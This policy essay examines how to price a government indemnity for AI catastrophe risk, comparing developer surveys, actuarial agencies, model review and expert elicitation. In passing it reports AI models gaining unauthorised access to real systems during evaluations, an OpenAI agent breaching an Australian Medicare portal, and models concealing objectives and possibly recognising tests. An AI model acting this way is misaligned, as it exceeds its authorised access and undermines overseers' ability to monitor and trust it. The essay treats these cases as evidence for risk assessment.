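# Who should set the price of AI catastrophe risk: agencies, expert panels, markets and audits

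## What the premium has to measure, and why developers' own estimates are not enough

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal liabilities. The United States government gave one to the operators of nuclear power plants because private insurers would not fully cover the worst accidents. Some researchers propose a similar arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer would pay the government a fee in advance, and the government would pay the developer's liabilities after a catastrophe. If the fee rises with the risk, a developer that makes its models safer pays less. Setting the fee therefore requires an estimate of the risk, and the developer, which knows the most about that risk, benefits from a low estimate.

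The main reason for a government to insure AI catastrophe risk is that it already carries the risk. A developer bankrupted by a disaster can't pay its victims' claims (lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof). Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that no government can credibly promise to refuse relief to the victims or a bailout to a critical industry. Taxpayers are therefore already the insurers of last resort, but they receive no premium. Charging developers a fee would give taxpayers some compensation and turn a large, uncertain future cost into a definite one that developers have to budget for now.

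### The arithmetic of the price

The premium is the fee for a year of cover. It starts with the pure premium, or expected annual loss, which is the probability of the covered event times the amount paid if it happens. Any charge added to that for expenses, capital or uncertainty is called a loading.

Imagine an indemnity that pays $50 billion if a covered catastrophe occurs. Three estimates of the annual probability give three very different prices:

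| Annual probability | Pure premium | Chance of ten years without the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 million | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | $50 million | 99.0% |
| 1% | $500 million | 90.4% |

No other input affects the premium nearly as much as the probability. If loadings add 20% to the pure premium, doubling them to 40% raises the total premium in the middle row from $60 million to $70 million, while a probability estimate ten times higher raises it from $60 million to $600 million. The payout matters too, but a legislature can set it by law. In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends capping what a developer can owe and doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. Raising the cap from $50 billion to $200 billion would quadruple the pure premium, but everyone would know the size of the increase.

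As the last column shows, a decade without a catastrophe is close to what all three estimates predict, so experience will not tell us which is right soon enough to be useful. Uncertainty about the probability itself, which economists call ambiguity, is normal for AI catastrophe risk.

Whoever sets the premium must also choose between a class rate and an individual rate. A class rate is the same for everyone who shares a listed trait. In the American nuclear programme, for example, the government charged each plant a fixed amount per unit of maximum power output. Trout points out that such a fee could reward only one kind of care, choosing a smaller reactor at the design stage, so an operator that trained its staff better still paid the same amount.

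For AI, the differences in risk within a class look large. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were similar in capability and age, but the results varied dramatically, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. Copyright leakage is far less serious than a catastrophe, but if safeguards against worse harms vary as much, a single rate for all models above a certain size would overcharge careful developers and subsidise careless ones. Setting a separate rate for each developer avoids this but requires information about that developer, most of which is held inside the company.

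### Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program

Trout's 2024 proposal is meant to obtain that information without letting developers set their own price. Anyone who trains a model above a threshold of effective compute would have to participate. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers would pay a fee for each training run rather than an annual premium, and Trout recommends making the fee depend on effective compute.

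A government agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, would put a value on the damage in each disaster scenario, while public and private experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a survey. For example, they might estimate how likely a given disaster is, within a given time, for an AI trained on a given amount of compute. The survey would be repeated regularly, perhaps every year, and the fee scale would stay fixed until the next one. A developer that had skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model during that period.

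Respondents would earn payments under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. A respondent who has nothing else at stake and expects a large enough majority of the others to be honest earns the most on average by being honest too.

Trout prefers a survey to an agency that inspects developers and makes its own estimates. An agency would be expensive, and it would struggle to learn what companies with far greater resources already know. A survey should draw on more private information at lower cost and make for a less hostile relationship with developers. It is also more secure, because a developer can report what its secrets imply about the risk without handing them over. That last reason is a good one, but it also means that nobody can check the developer's estimate against the evidence behind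 it.

Developers do have something else at stake, because they pay the fee. One of Trout's two answers is to make the truth-telling payment large enough to outweigh the saving from a lie. In the worked case, if the programme averages twenty answers and a developer that believes the probability is 1% reports 0.1%, the average falls by 0.045 percentage points, which saves that developer $22.5 million a year. If five of the twenty do the same, each saves $112.5 million a year. The payment has to put more than that at risk, and Trout would add heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

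Trout also wants independent experts to far outnumber developers, which greatly reduces the gain from lying. With two hundred respondents, a single developer that lies saves only $2.25 million. But developers were invited for their knowledge, and under a simple average, adding experts reduces the influence of that knowledge exactly as much as it reduces the influence of a lie.

The other answer is to leave a developer's estimate out when calculating that developer's own fee. This removes the direct gain from lying, but it also excludes the best-informed estimate of that developer's risk. Developers would still estimate their competitors' risk, and they would be tempted to report high because a high estimate raises a rival's costs. Trout relies on this temptation to undermine collusion, since developers would all save money by agreeing to report low but each would be tempted to break the agreement.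 The same temptation could also push estimates above the true figure. The truth-telling payment still has to prevent that, and Trout accepts that it needs more testing.

The sample question also falls short of the aim. Asking about "an AI trained on compute x" yields a single rate for every developer at that level of compute, much as the nuclear scheme set rates by megawatts. Two developers with equal compute but very different safeguards would get the same rate. To price them separately, the survey would have to ask about each by name, and the independent experts would need to know what happens inside each company.

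### The case for distrust

The easiest claim to support is that developers hold information others lack. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported the prospectus's disclosure that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A price setter would want to examine both the incident and this reassurance, but the logs that would settle the matter belong to the company.

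A developer has the logs and the best evidence available, but it may still be badly wrong about the probability of catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

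Developers also gain from a low estimate. If the true annual probability in the worked case is 1% and the price setter accepts 0.1%, the developer saves $450 million a year. If the catastrophe happens, the government pays the same $50 billion whichever estimate was used.

Developers' public candour about AI risk is weak evidence that they would be candid in the estimates used to set their premiums. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. One could take this as a sign that developers are not hiding the risk, since a company that wanted to look safe would not say such things. But the statement does not raise Anthropic's premiums today, has no time limit, and concerns an event after which no one could collect. Setting a premium requires an annual probability for a defined, payable event, and hundreds of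 millions of dollars would depend on that figure.

A price setter who collected sincere estimates from the leading AI companies could still get a number that is too low. Trout bases this argument on the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the prize. Similarly, the developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they had the fewest hesitations.

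Developers also control disclosure, and the best-documented case is from Australia. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was working on a research task about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to set out the later events day by day. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox for security tips at the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office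 nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI volunteered the information, offered a briefing, and said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient-level records, so the record does not show a cover-up. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. The 83 days between the breach and the email are what matter for pricing. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew while the Australian government did not. An insurer setting a premium on 1 September from the information available to outsiders would have missed an event that was already in the company's files. The Australian government now plans a regulator with power to penalise developers that fail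 to report such incidents "rapidly", which would shorten the delay in reporting but do little about the delay in detection.

Trout and colleagues write that policyholders in ordinary insurance often answer application questionnaires wrongly, through honest misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation, and that certification and audits do better. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which issues its own certification standard, so the report's claims deserve some discount. The point about questionnaires is still plausible, and a frontier developer would have far more money at stake in its answers than a typical policyholder.

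Developers' estimates should count as evidence, but developers have a stake in the price, so someone else should set it.

### Losses that insurance can pay, and one that nobody can

"Catastrophe" covers too wide a range of losses to price as one thing. Insurers use the word for losses from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars upward, while people in AI policy usually mean something much larger. Trout and colleagues draw a line at about $50 billion, as a rule of thumb. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover below it, for instance when a fault at one model provider hits thousands of businesses at once. They compare this to the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024, which cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars. Risks above the line are what they call societal-scale, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism or loss of control over an AI system. They compare these to the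 attacks of 11 September 2001, at roughly $150 billion in American losses, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at roughly $20 trillion.

The worked case is near that line, where private capacity runs out and a government has to supply the money. Even there, the premium is a poor way to save for a disaster. If a $50 billion loss has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, one developer's pure premium is $50 million a year, which would take a thousand years to add up to the loss. After a disaster, the government would therefore pay almost entirely from taxes and borrowing. The premium is more useful for making the developer take the risk into account while it is still deciding what to build.

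With extinction, that is the only purpose left, because no institution could compensate anyone afterwards. Trout notes that governments would be as judgment-proof as companies. The formula then has no payout to multiply by the probability, so the agency has to substitute a value for the harm. Trout accepts that the fee then looks like a Pigouvian tax, which charges an activity for the damage it imposes on others. An agency that put the harm at $50 trillion would charge $5 billion a year for a probability of 0.01%, a thousand times the figure in the table. A cap written into law could not settle whether $50 trillion was the right value.

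An alternative is to charge developers for lesser harms that correlate with uninsurable catastrophes. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts do this after the fact, through punitive damages. Trout replies that such harms may be hard to find, that juries would estimate the correlated risks erratically, that the damages might violate constitutional due process, and that developers might prefer to invest in good lawyers rather than safety. Except for the constitutional point, these objections concern who estimates the risk and how clearly the estimate is conveyed to developers, and a premium faces both difficulties too.

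### Where the market stands

Private insurers are for now pulling back from covering AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, filed clauses effective January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and that American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. They regard this as a healthy correction, because older policies that don't mention AI may cover harms from it that no one has priced. A few specialist insurers still sell explicit AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million, a thousandth of the payout in the worked case.

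Anthropic warned in its prospectus, in wording that Nolan quotes, that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry may not either. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. The prospectus also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance did not fully pay for, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers' exclusions and low limits support the warning, which alone would prove little because a company selling shares has reason to list every conceivable danger. Insurers do not have that incentive. A government that wanted to charge for a $50 billion indemnity would find no market rate to copy.

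### Three tests for a price setter

An estimate from an agency, panel, market or auditor has to be better than the developer's own. Whether it is depends on three properties.

An accurate estimate is close to the true probability, both for the industry on average and for each developer. An estimate that is right only on average can't distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one, so it gives neither a reason to improve. Nobody will observe enough catastrophes to check the estimates, so the evidence for a method's accuracy has to come from how it performs on questions whose answers become known.

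Manipulability is how far, and how cheaply, an interested party can move the price without changing the risk. Lowering the risk estimate from 1% to 0.1% would save a developer $450 million a year. If developers could get that reduction by spending $10 million on trades, consultants or rehearsing for tests, at least one would probably try.

Exposure to capture is the risk that a price setter comes to serve the firms it prices, as might happen to an auditor whose fees come from the companies it scores. This differs from manipulation, where someone fools a price setter that is still trying to get the number right. Capture tends to be slow, and it is harder to detect than manipulation because, with probabilities this small, no single estimate need look wrong.

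## An actuarial agency that builds the rate from models

A public agency could set the price by modelling each developer's expected losses and publishing a rate. It would decide only what the indemnity costs, not whether a developer may train or release a model, which is a safety regulator's decision. If the agency set the rate too low, taxpayers would bear the loss, whereas an insurer that guesses too low loses its own money. Private modelling firms such as Verisk and Moody's, which sell catastrophe estimates to insurers, can't compel anyone to hand over data. A legislature could give an agency that power, which is the best reason to want one.

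### Building the rate

The technique comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a disaster by breaking it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining those probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees on a complex engineered system. An event tree starts from an initiating event and splits at each later point where things can go well or badly. The probability of reaching the end of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

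Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the approach to AI and have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each one. An indemnity needs the same baseline, because a developer should pay only for the catastrophes that its model makes more likely.

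Suppose an agency is pricing one developer's cover in the worked case, and the only scenario is that criminals use the developer's model to attack critical infrastructure. The probabilities here are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access: during the year, criminals get use of the model with its safeguards defeated | 20% | 20% |
| Attack: they use it against critical infrastructure | 25% | 5% |
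| Breach: the attack gets past the defenders | 20% | 1% |
| Scale: the losses are large enough to trigger the indemnity | 10% | 0.1% |

The pure premium is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. Halving any one of the four probabilities cuts the premium to $25 million, and doubling any one raises it to $100 million. If the agency's estimates of all four are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the premium comes out at about $3 million if they are too low or $800 million if they are too high.

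Errors of a factor of two are easy to make. If one expert thinks defenders stop 80% of such attacks and another thinks they stop 90%, they will probably think they roughly agree, but the first expert's premium will be twice the second's.

Estimating the steps separately can also miss links between them. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Suppose the developer's model is equally likely to be a mediocre hacker or an excellent one. If it is mediocre, the Breach and Scale probabilities are 5% and 2%. If it is excellent, they are 35% and 18%. The averages are the 20% and 10% in the table, but the correct premium is $80 million, because the two high probabilities occur together. An agency could model such links explicitly, but ten parameters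 form forty-five pairs, and there is hardly any data on most of them.

The tree also covers only one scenario. Two more scenarios at 0.05% each would double the premium, so an agency that leaves out scenarios will charge too little. Participants in the 22-expert workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suspected that, for this reason, many existing methods give only a lower bound on the risk.

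*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to lengthen the list. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team would regularly write detailed scenarios, moving events out of the unimagined group, and insurance underwriters would then estimate their probabilities and losses. The paper proposes keeping the two jobs independent. That seems right, since underwriters who wrote their own scenarios might favour the disasters they already know how to price. But any list will omit some catastrophes. The agency could restrict the indemnity to listed scenarios, which would leave taxpayers exposed to the rest, or cover everything and add a loading to the rate for the omissions.

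### Estimating the losses

The American terrorism insurance programme has a cheap way to estimate how bad a scenario would be. Once a year, in an exercise called a data call, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to report what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crashed a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disabled a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing the same for AI catastrophes. They report a response rate of at least 90% among the relevant insurers and put the terrorism programme's outlays at $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. Trout and colleagues suggest an even smaller step, which is for the Treasury to use an AI-enabled attack as the scenario for one of its existing exercises.

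The terrorism data call produces losses without probabilities, so in the tree it would help only with the Scale step. Insurers are also excluding AI from their policies, so if the Treasury asked what an AI catastrophe would cost them, the reported losses would shrink each year even if the damage to society did not. The Treasury would have to ask about total losses, insured or not, and insurers know less about those.

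### Choosing an exposure base and revising the rate

The agency then needs an exposure base, the quantity it multiplies by the rate. In workers' compensation insurance, this is payroll. Trout chooses effective compute per training run, which has the advantage that the agency can measure it before anyone uses the model. But the fee is a single payment, while the danger lasts as long as the model is in use.

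For businesses that deploy AI agents, Trout and colleagues prefer to measure usage directly, for example by counting calls to a model or the volume of text it processes. They compare this to the devices commercial motor insurers use to record driving. Usage works less well as a measure for a frontier developer. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was working inside OpenAI, so a count of customers' usage would not have included it. Usage figures also exclude criminals' use of a stolen model, and a developer could cut its premium by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. The base probably has to vary with the scenario, with misuse and accidents priced on all usage, including internal use, and theft priced at a flat annual charge per model.

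Finally, the agency has to publish the rate and decide when to change it. Trout would fix the scale for perhaps a year at a time. But by the figure Trout and colleagues use, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold between annual revisions. The workshop participants generally wanted new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, to trigger an update. But developers would find it hard to budget for a rate that could change in any month. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the rate for each model and calculate a new one when the developer releases a successor or reports a serious incident.

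### Nuclear fees and hurricane models

For a given amount of cover, the fee for the American nuclear indemnity depends only on the exposure base, which is the reactor's thermal capacity. The NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees* sets a top rate of $30 a year per thousand kilowatts, for indemnities between $400 million and $500 million. A reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat would owe $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. If that were a pure premium, it would imply a 0.018% annual chance of a full payout. A reactor half the size would owe half as much for the same cover, as if it were half as likely to have an accident that large.

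The rate also falls by $6 for each $100 million reduction in indemnity, so every slice of cover costs the same, although an accident that exhausts the whole indemnity must be less likely than one that uses only part of it. The rule dates from 1960, fifteen years before the Reactor Safety Study, so there was no good model to base it on. An AI agency that charged a fixed amount per unit of compute could also plead the lack of a good model, but developers would have as little reason to take care as plant operators did.

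Florida has gone much further in deciding which models to trust. Its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of experts, to examine the computer models that insurers use to set home insurance rates, partly to resolve conflicts among actuaries (*Fla. Stat. 627.0628*). The commission publishes standards and must by law revise them every odd-numbered year, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). It also sends a team to examine models on site. The team spent five days in March and April 2025 on Verisk's hurricane model, according to the commission's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025). Participants included software engineers, an information security manager and an outside peer reviewer. Once the commission accepts a model, insurers can use it in the residential rates they file with the state, as Mixides (2025)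 reported in *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications* when Moody's passed.

Florida also has a public hurricane model, and *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* provides for the use of insurers' loss and exposure data in it. The same law holds the public model to the standards that private ones must meet. The commission's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025) records a three-day visit to the university that runs the model. An AI agency could likewise build one model itself and let outsiders submit others for the same review. California began reviewing wildfire models for ratemaking in 2025, so hurricanes are no longer the only peril a state treats this way.

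Two models that meet Florida's standards can still estimate different losses for the same house. Florida has accepted models from several competing firms; Insurance Journal reported that those of Karen Clark & Co. and Cotality were the first to pass the latest standards. If an AI agency accepted several models and let developers choose among them, each would choose the one that gave the lowest premium, so the agency would have to combine the results itself. Jackson and colleagues favour averaging the results of several models. If three models put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.5%, their mean gives a premium of about $103 million and their median gives $50 million. The agency could not weight the models by past success, as weather forecasters can, because AI catastrophe models have no track record.

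That lack of a record is the biggest difference from Florida. Hurricane modellers can compare their results with past storms and claims. Reviewers of an AI risk model could check its reasoning, code and sensitivity to each assumption, but they still wouldn't know whether 0.1% was right. They could test some steps separately. For example, uplift studies give novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task such as hacking, and the results would be evidence about the Breach step. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years also limits how high estimates of that risk can be. These checks would expose a badly wrong model, but several models that produce very different premiums could pass them all.

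*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a workbook that leads an assessor from a system's capabilities to possible harms and collects the results in a report card. It sorts risks into broad bands, each spanning orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities. The bands reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures would, and they may be enough for deciding which risks to deal with first, but they work badly for billing. If neighbouring bands differ tenfold, a developer just above a boundary could owe $500 million and one just below it $50 million, and both would spend heavily on arguing about the boundary.

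### Getting the data

Different people hold the evidence for each step of the tree. For Access, the agency would need the developer's security logs, its records of people defeating the safeguards, and permission to run its own tests. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever voluntarily report near misses that could hurt their reputations, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information. They conclude that governments will have to require disclosure. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents, though much of this information will go only to regulators. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to report critical safety incidents. A separate pricing agency would need a legal right to see those reports.

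A risk-based premium makes it more expensive for developers to report incidents. If a report led the agency to raise the Access probability from 20% to 40%, it would cost the developer $50 million a year. If the agency catches half of the developers that conceal incidents, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $100 million just to offset one year's saving. The workshop participants suggested safe harbours, which legally protect those who disclose a danger in good faith. A safe harbour could protect a developer from a lawsuit, but if it also stopped the incident from affecting the premium, the agency would be ignoring some of its best evidence.

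Evidence on the Attack step would come from logs of how customers use the model and from intelligence on criminal groups. Governments may also hold the best evidence on the Breach step, because they run classified tests of what frontier models can contribute to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Trout and colleagues propose that governments give insurers summary scores from these tests, which no private evaluator could produce. An actuarial agency with cleared staff could read the full results. A high score would mean that a model can help an attacker, but the agency would still have to estimate how often anyone will try. A developer that had to pay more because of a secret score would also have an obvious reason to sue.

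Secrecy also affects what the agency can publish. The workshop participants supported tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and only trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. The agency would at least have to show each developer the figures behind its premium. A developer that knew only its total premium could not tell whether to spend money on security, better safeguards or monitoring for misuse.

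### Would an agency be worth its cost?

Trout objected to an agency because of its cost and the information gap. Whether the cost is bearable depends mainly on the size of the risk. If five developers each paid the $50 million premium, the programme would collect $250 million a year. An agency with ten times the outlays of the terrorism programme would spend $40 million to $70 million of that, a loading of 16% to 28% of the pure premium, which is heavy but bearable. If the right probability were 0.01%, the programme would collect only $25 million, less than the same agency would cost. Nobody has published a budget for such an agency, and it may cost more than this comparison suggests, because insurers do most of the terrorism programme's estimating in-house.

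The information gap is the more serious objection, but Trout's companion paper answers much of it with evidence that outsiders with access can learn a lot about a dangerous and secretive business. Nuclear insurers had too few accidents to price from claims, so they modelled the causes of accidents and sent specialised engineers to inspect the plants regularly. Trout and colleagues add that these insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, and that engineers' reports can change a plant's premium by up to about 40%.

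Trout thinks insurers would do this better than public agencies, which have fewer resources and no profit motive to discipline them. A fee on developers could fix the agencies' shortage of money, though probably not their lack of discipline. But the private insurers he has in mind will not cover losses as large as those in the worked case, and the survey he proposes instead relies mostly on independent experts who have no right to enter a developer's offices. Those experts would give better answers if they could read an inspector's report first.

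Inspection would help most by revealing differences between developers. Without inside information, an agency might put the Access probability at 20% for everyone. If inspectors then found that 5% was right for one developer and 40% for another, their premiums would become $12.5 million and $100 million. If the agency had misjudged the other three steps equally for both, the premiums would be too high or too low, but the careless developer would still pay eight times as much as the careful one. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that give different estimates of total damage but identify the same safeguards as most valuable. An agency could get the overall level of premiums badly wrong and still reward the right behaviour, although the level also matters because it determines how much money a developer saves by improving.

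Inspectors cannot collect knowledge that the developer lacks. OpenAI may have been unaware of the Medicare breach for weeks, so an inspector who visited during that time and read every incident report might have found nothing. Frontier models also change much faster than reactors, and the workshop participants worried that models may recognise when someone is testing them. Mandatory reporting and inspection can bring the agency close to the developer's understanding of the risk. This is a large improvement on an application form, but the developer's understanding may be poor.

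Inspectors' findings also have to be converted into probabilities. Inspectors might report that testers defeated a developer's safeguards in 6 of 200 attempts. To estimate from this that criminals have, say, a 20% chance of doing the same within a year, the agency would have to judge who will try, how often and with what skill. Because there is no record of catastrophes to base those judgements on, it would have to ask experts, and the premium would depend on which experts it chose and how it combined their answers.

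## Panels of experts whose judgments are elicited and weighted

An elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities from experts. It aims to measure something about the world, so it uses informed people rather than the representative sample an opinion survey needs to find out what a population thinks. Suppose an agency wants the probability that an AI-assisted attack gets past the defenders of critical infrastructure (the Breach step in the event tree). It would define the event exactly, pick perhaps twenty people who understand such attacks and show them the inspectors' findings. It would then ask each person for a central estimate and a range, and combine the answers by a rule announced beforehand.

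*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two ways to combine experts' answers. A facilitator can lead the experts towards a consensus, or an analyst can apply a formula to their separate estimates. According to the paper, some specialists call a protocol "structured" only if it also tests the experts on questions with known answers. Trout's proposed survey would not qualify, because it pays respondents for honesty but doesn't test how good their judgment is.

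### The main protocols

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts separately and anonymously answer a questionnaire, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity stops a famous professor from dominating the group, but people may still move towards the average answer without being persuaded by the reasons for it.

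In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert makes a private estimate, sees the others' estimates, discusses the differences and makes a second private estimate. The analyst then averages the second estimates. The discussion is meant to expose misread questions and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts make private judgements, debate them, and then agree on one probability distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. This produces a single answer with reasons, but the answer depends heavily on the facilitator and on who argues best.

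The SSHAC process is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which reported to American nuclear authorities in 1997. Two large studies had produced very different estimates of earthquake risk for the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and in one of them a single expert's model of ground shaking had a large effect on the average. The committee attributed the difference more to procedure than to geology. Its process separates proponents, who argue for a particular model, from evaluators, who must represent the full range of views that informed specialists could defend. The most demanding of its four levels can take years, so it suits a power plant better than an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

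### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts and weights them by their results. The experts answer the real questions along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions call for predictions in the same field that can be checked shortly after the elicitation. For AI, the analyst might ask how many of 200 attempts to defeat a new model's safeguards will succeed in a government test next month.

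For each seed question an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares pₖ, and let sₖ be the shares that actually fall in each bin over N questions. The calibration score, as Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets it out, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

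C = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ) )

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. An expert could score well on calibration alone by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. If rₖ is the fraction of a question's plausible range that bin k covers, the information score is the average over the questions of

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score when that distribution is scored as if it were another expert.

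Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with a plausible range of 0 to 100. Expert A always gives 30, 50 and 70, and Expert B always gives 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score, C | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score, I | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight, with no cut-off | 80% | 20% |

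B's ranges are half as wide, which doubles the information score, but four of the ten true answers fall outside them when only one should. Suppose A puts the annual probability in the worked case at 0.1% and B puts it at 1%. Equal weights give a probability of 0.55% and an annual premium of $275 million. Cooke's weights give 0.28% and $140 million. If two more true answers had fallen outside B's ranges, one above and one below, B's calibration score would have dropped to 0.002 and the premium under Cooke's weights would have fallen by $88 million, to $52 million.

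Gaps this large are normal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in those studies were statistically accurate.

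### How pooling decides the price

Three experts put the annual probability in the worked case at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 0.37%, which gives a premium of $185 million. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 0.1%, which gives a premium of $50 million. The choice of mean therefore changes the annual premium by $135 million, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

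The argument for the arithmetic mean is that a premium should cover the agency's expected payout. If the agency thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, its probability of a catastrophe is 0.37%, and its expected payout is $185 million a year. If it charges $50 million, taxpayers cover the remaining $135 million a year in expectation.

Arithmetic means for separate scenarios also add up to the mean of the experts' totals. Suppose one expert gives a cyber catastrophe a 1% probability and a biological one 0.01%, and another expert gives the reverse. Both put the total at 1.01%, which implies a premium of $505 million. If the agency took the geometric mean for each scenario, it would get 0.1% for each and charge $100 million, about a fifth as much. A developer could then lower its bill by persuading the agency to split its scenarios more finely.

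One argument for the geometric mean is that experts often multiply estimates for several uncertain steps, so their errors are multiplicative too. If one expert's answer is twice the true value and another's is half of it, the geometric mean is exactly right and the arithmetic mean is 25% too high. Colson and Cooke note that geometric pooling tends to concentrate on the values where experts agree, and that its advocates also value external Bayesianity, which means the result is the same whether experts update on shared evidence before or after someone pools their views.

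That last advantage nearly disappears at low probabilities. Suppose everyone agrees that a new finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Updating the three experts' probabilities separately and then taking their arithmetic mean gives 3.4%, while averaging first and then updating gives 3.6%.

Colson and Cooke also give the example of two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 99%. The arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of their probabilities that the event won't happen is also about 10%, so the two results add up to only 20%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds makes them add up to 100%. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) pools geometrically, and combined its three forecasts of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster into 2.6%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 4.3%.

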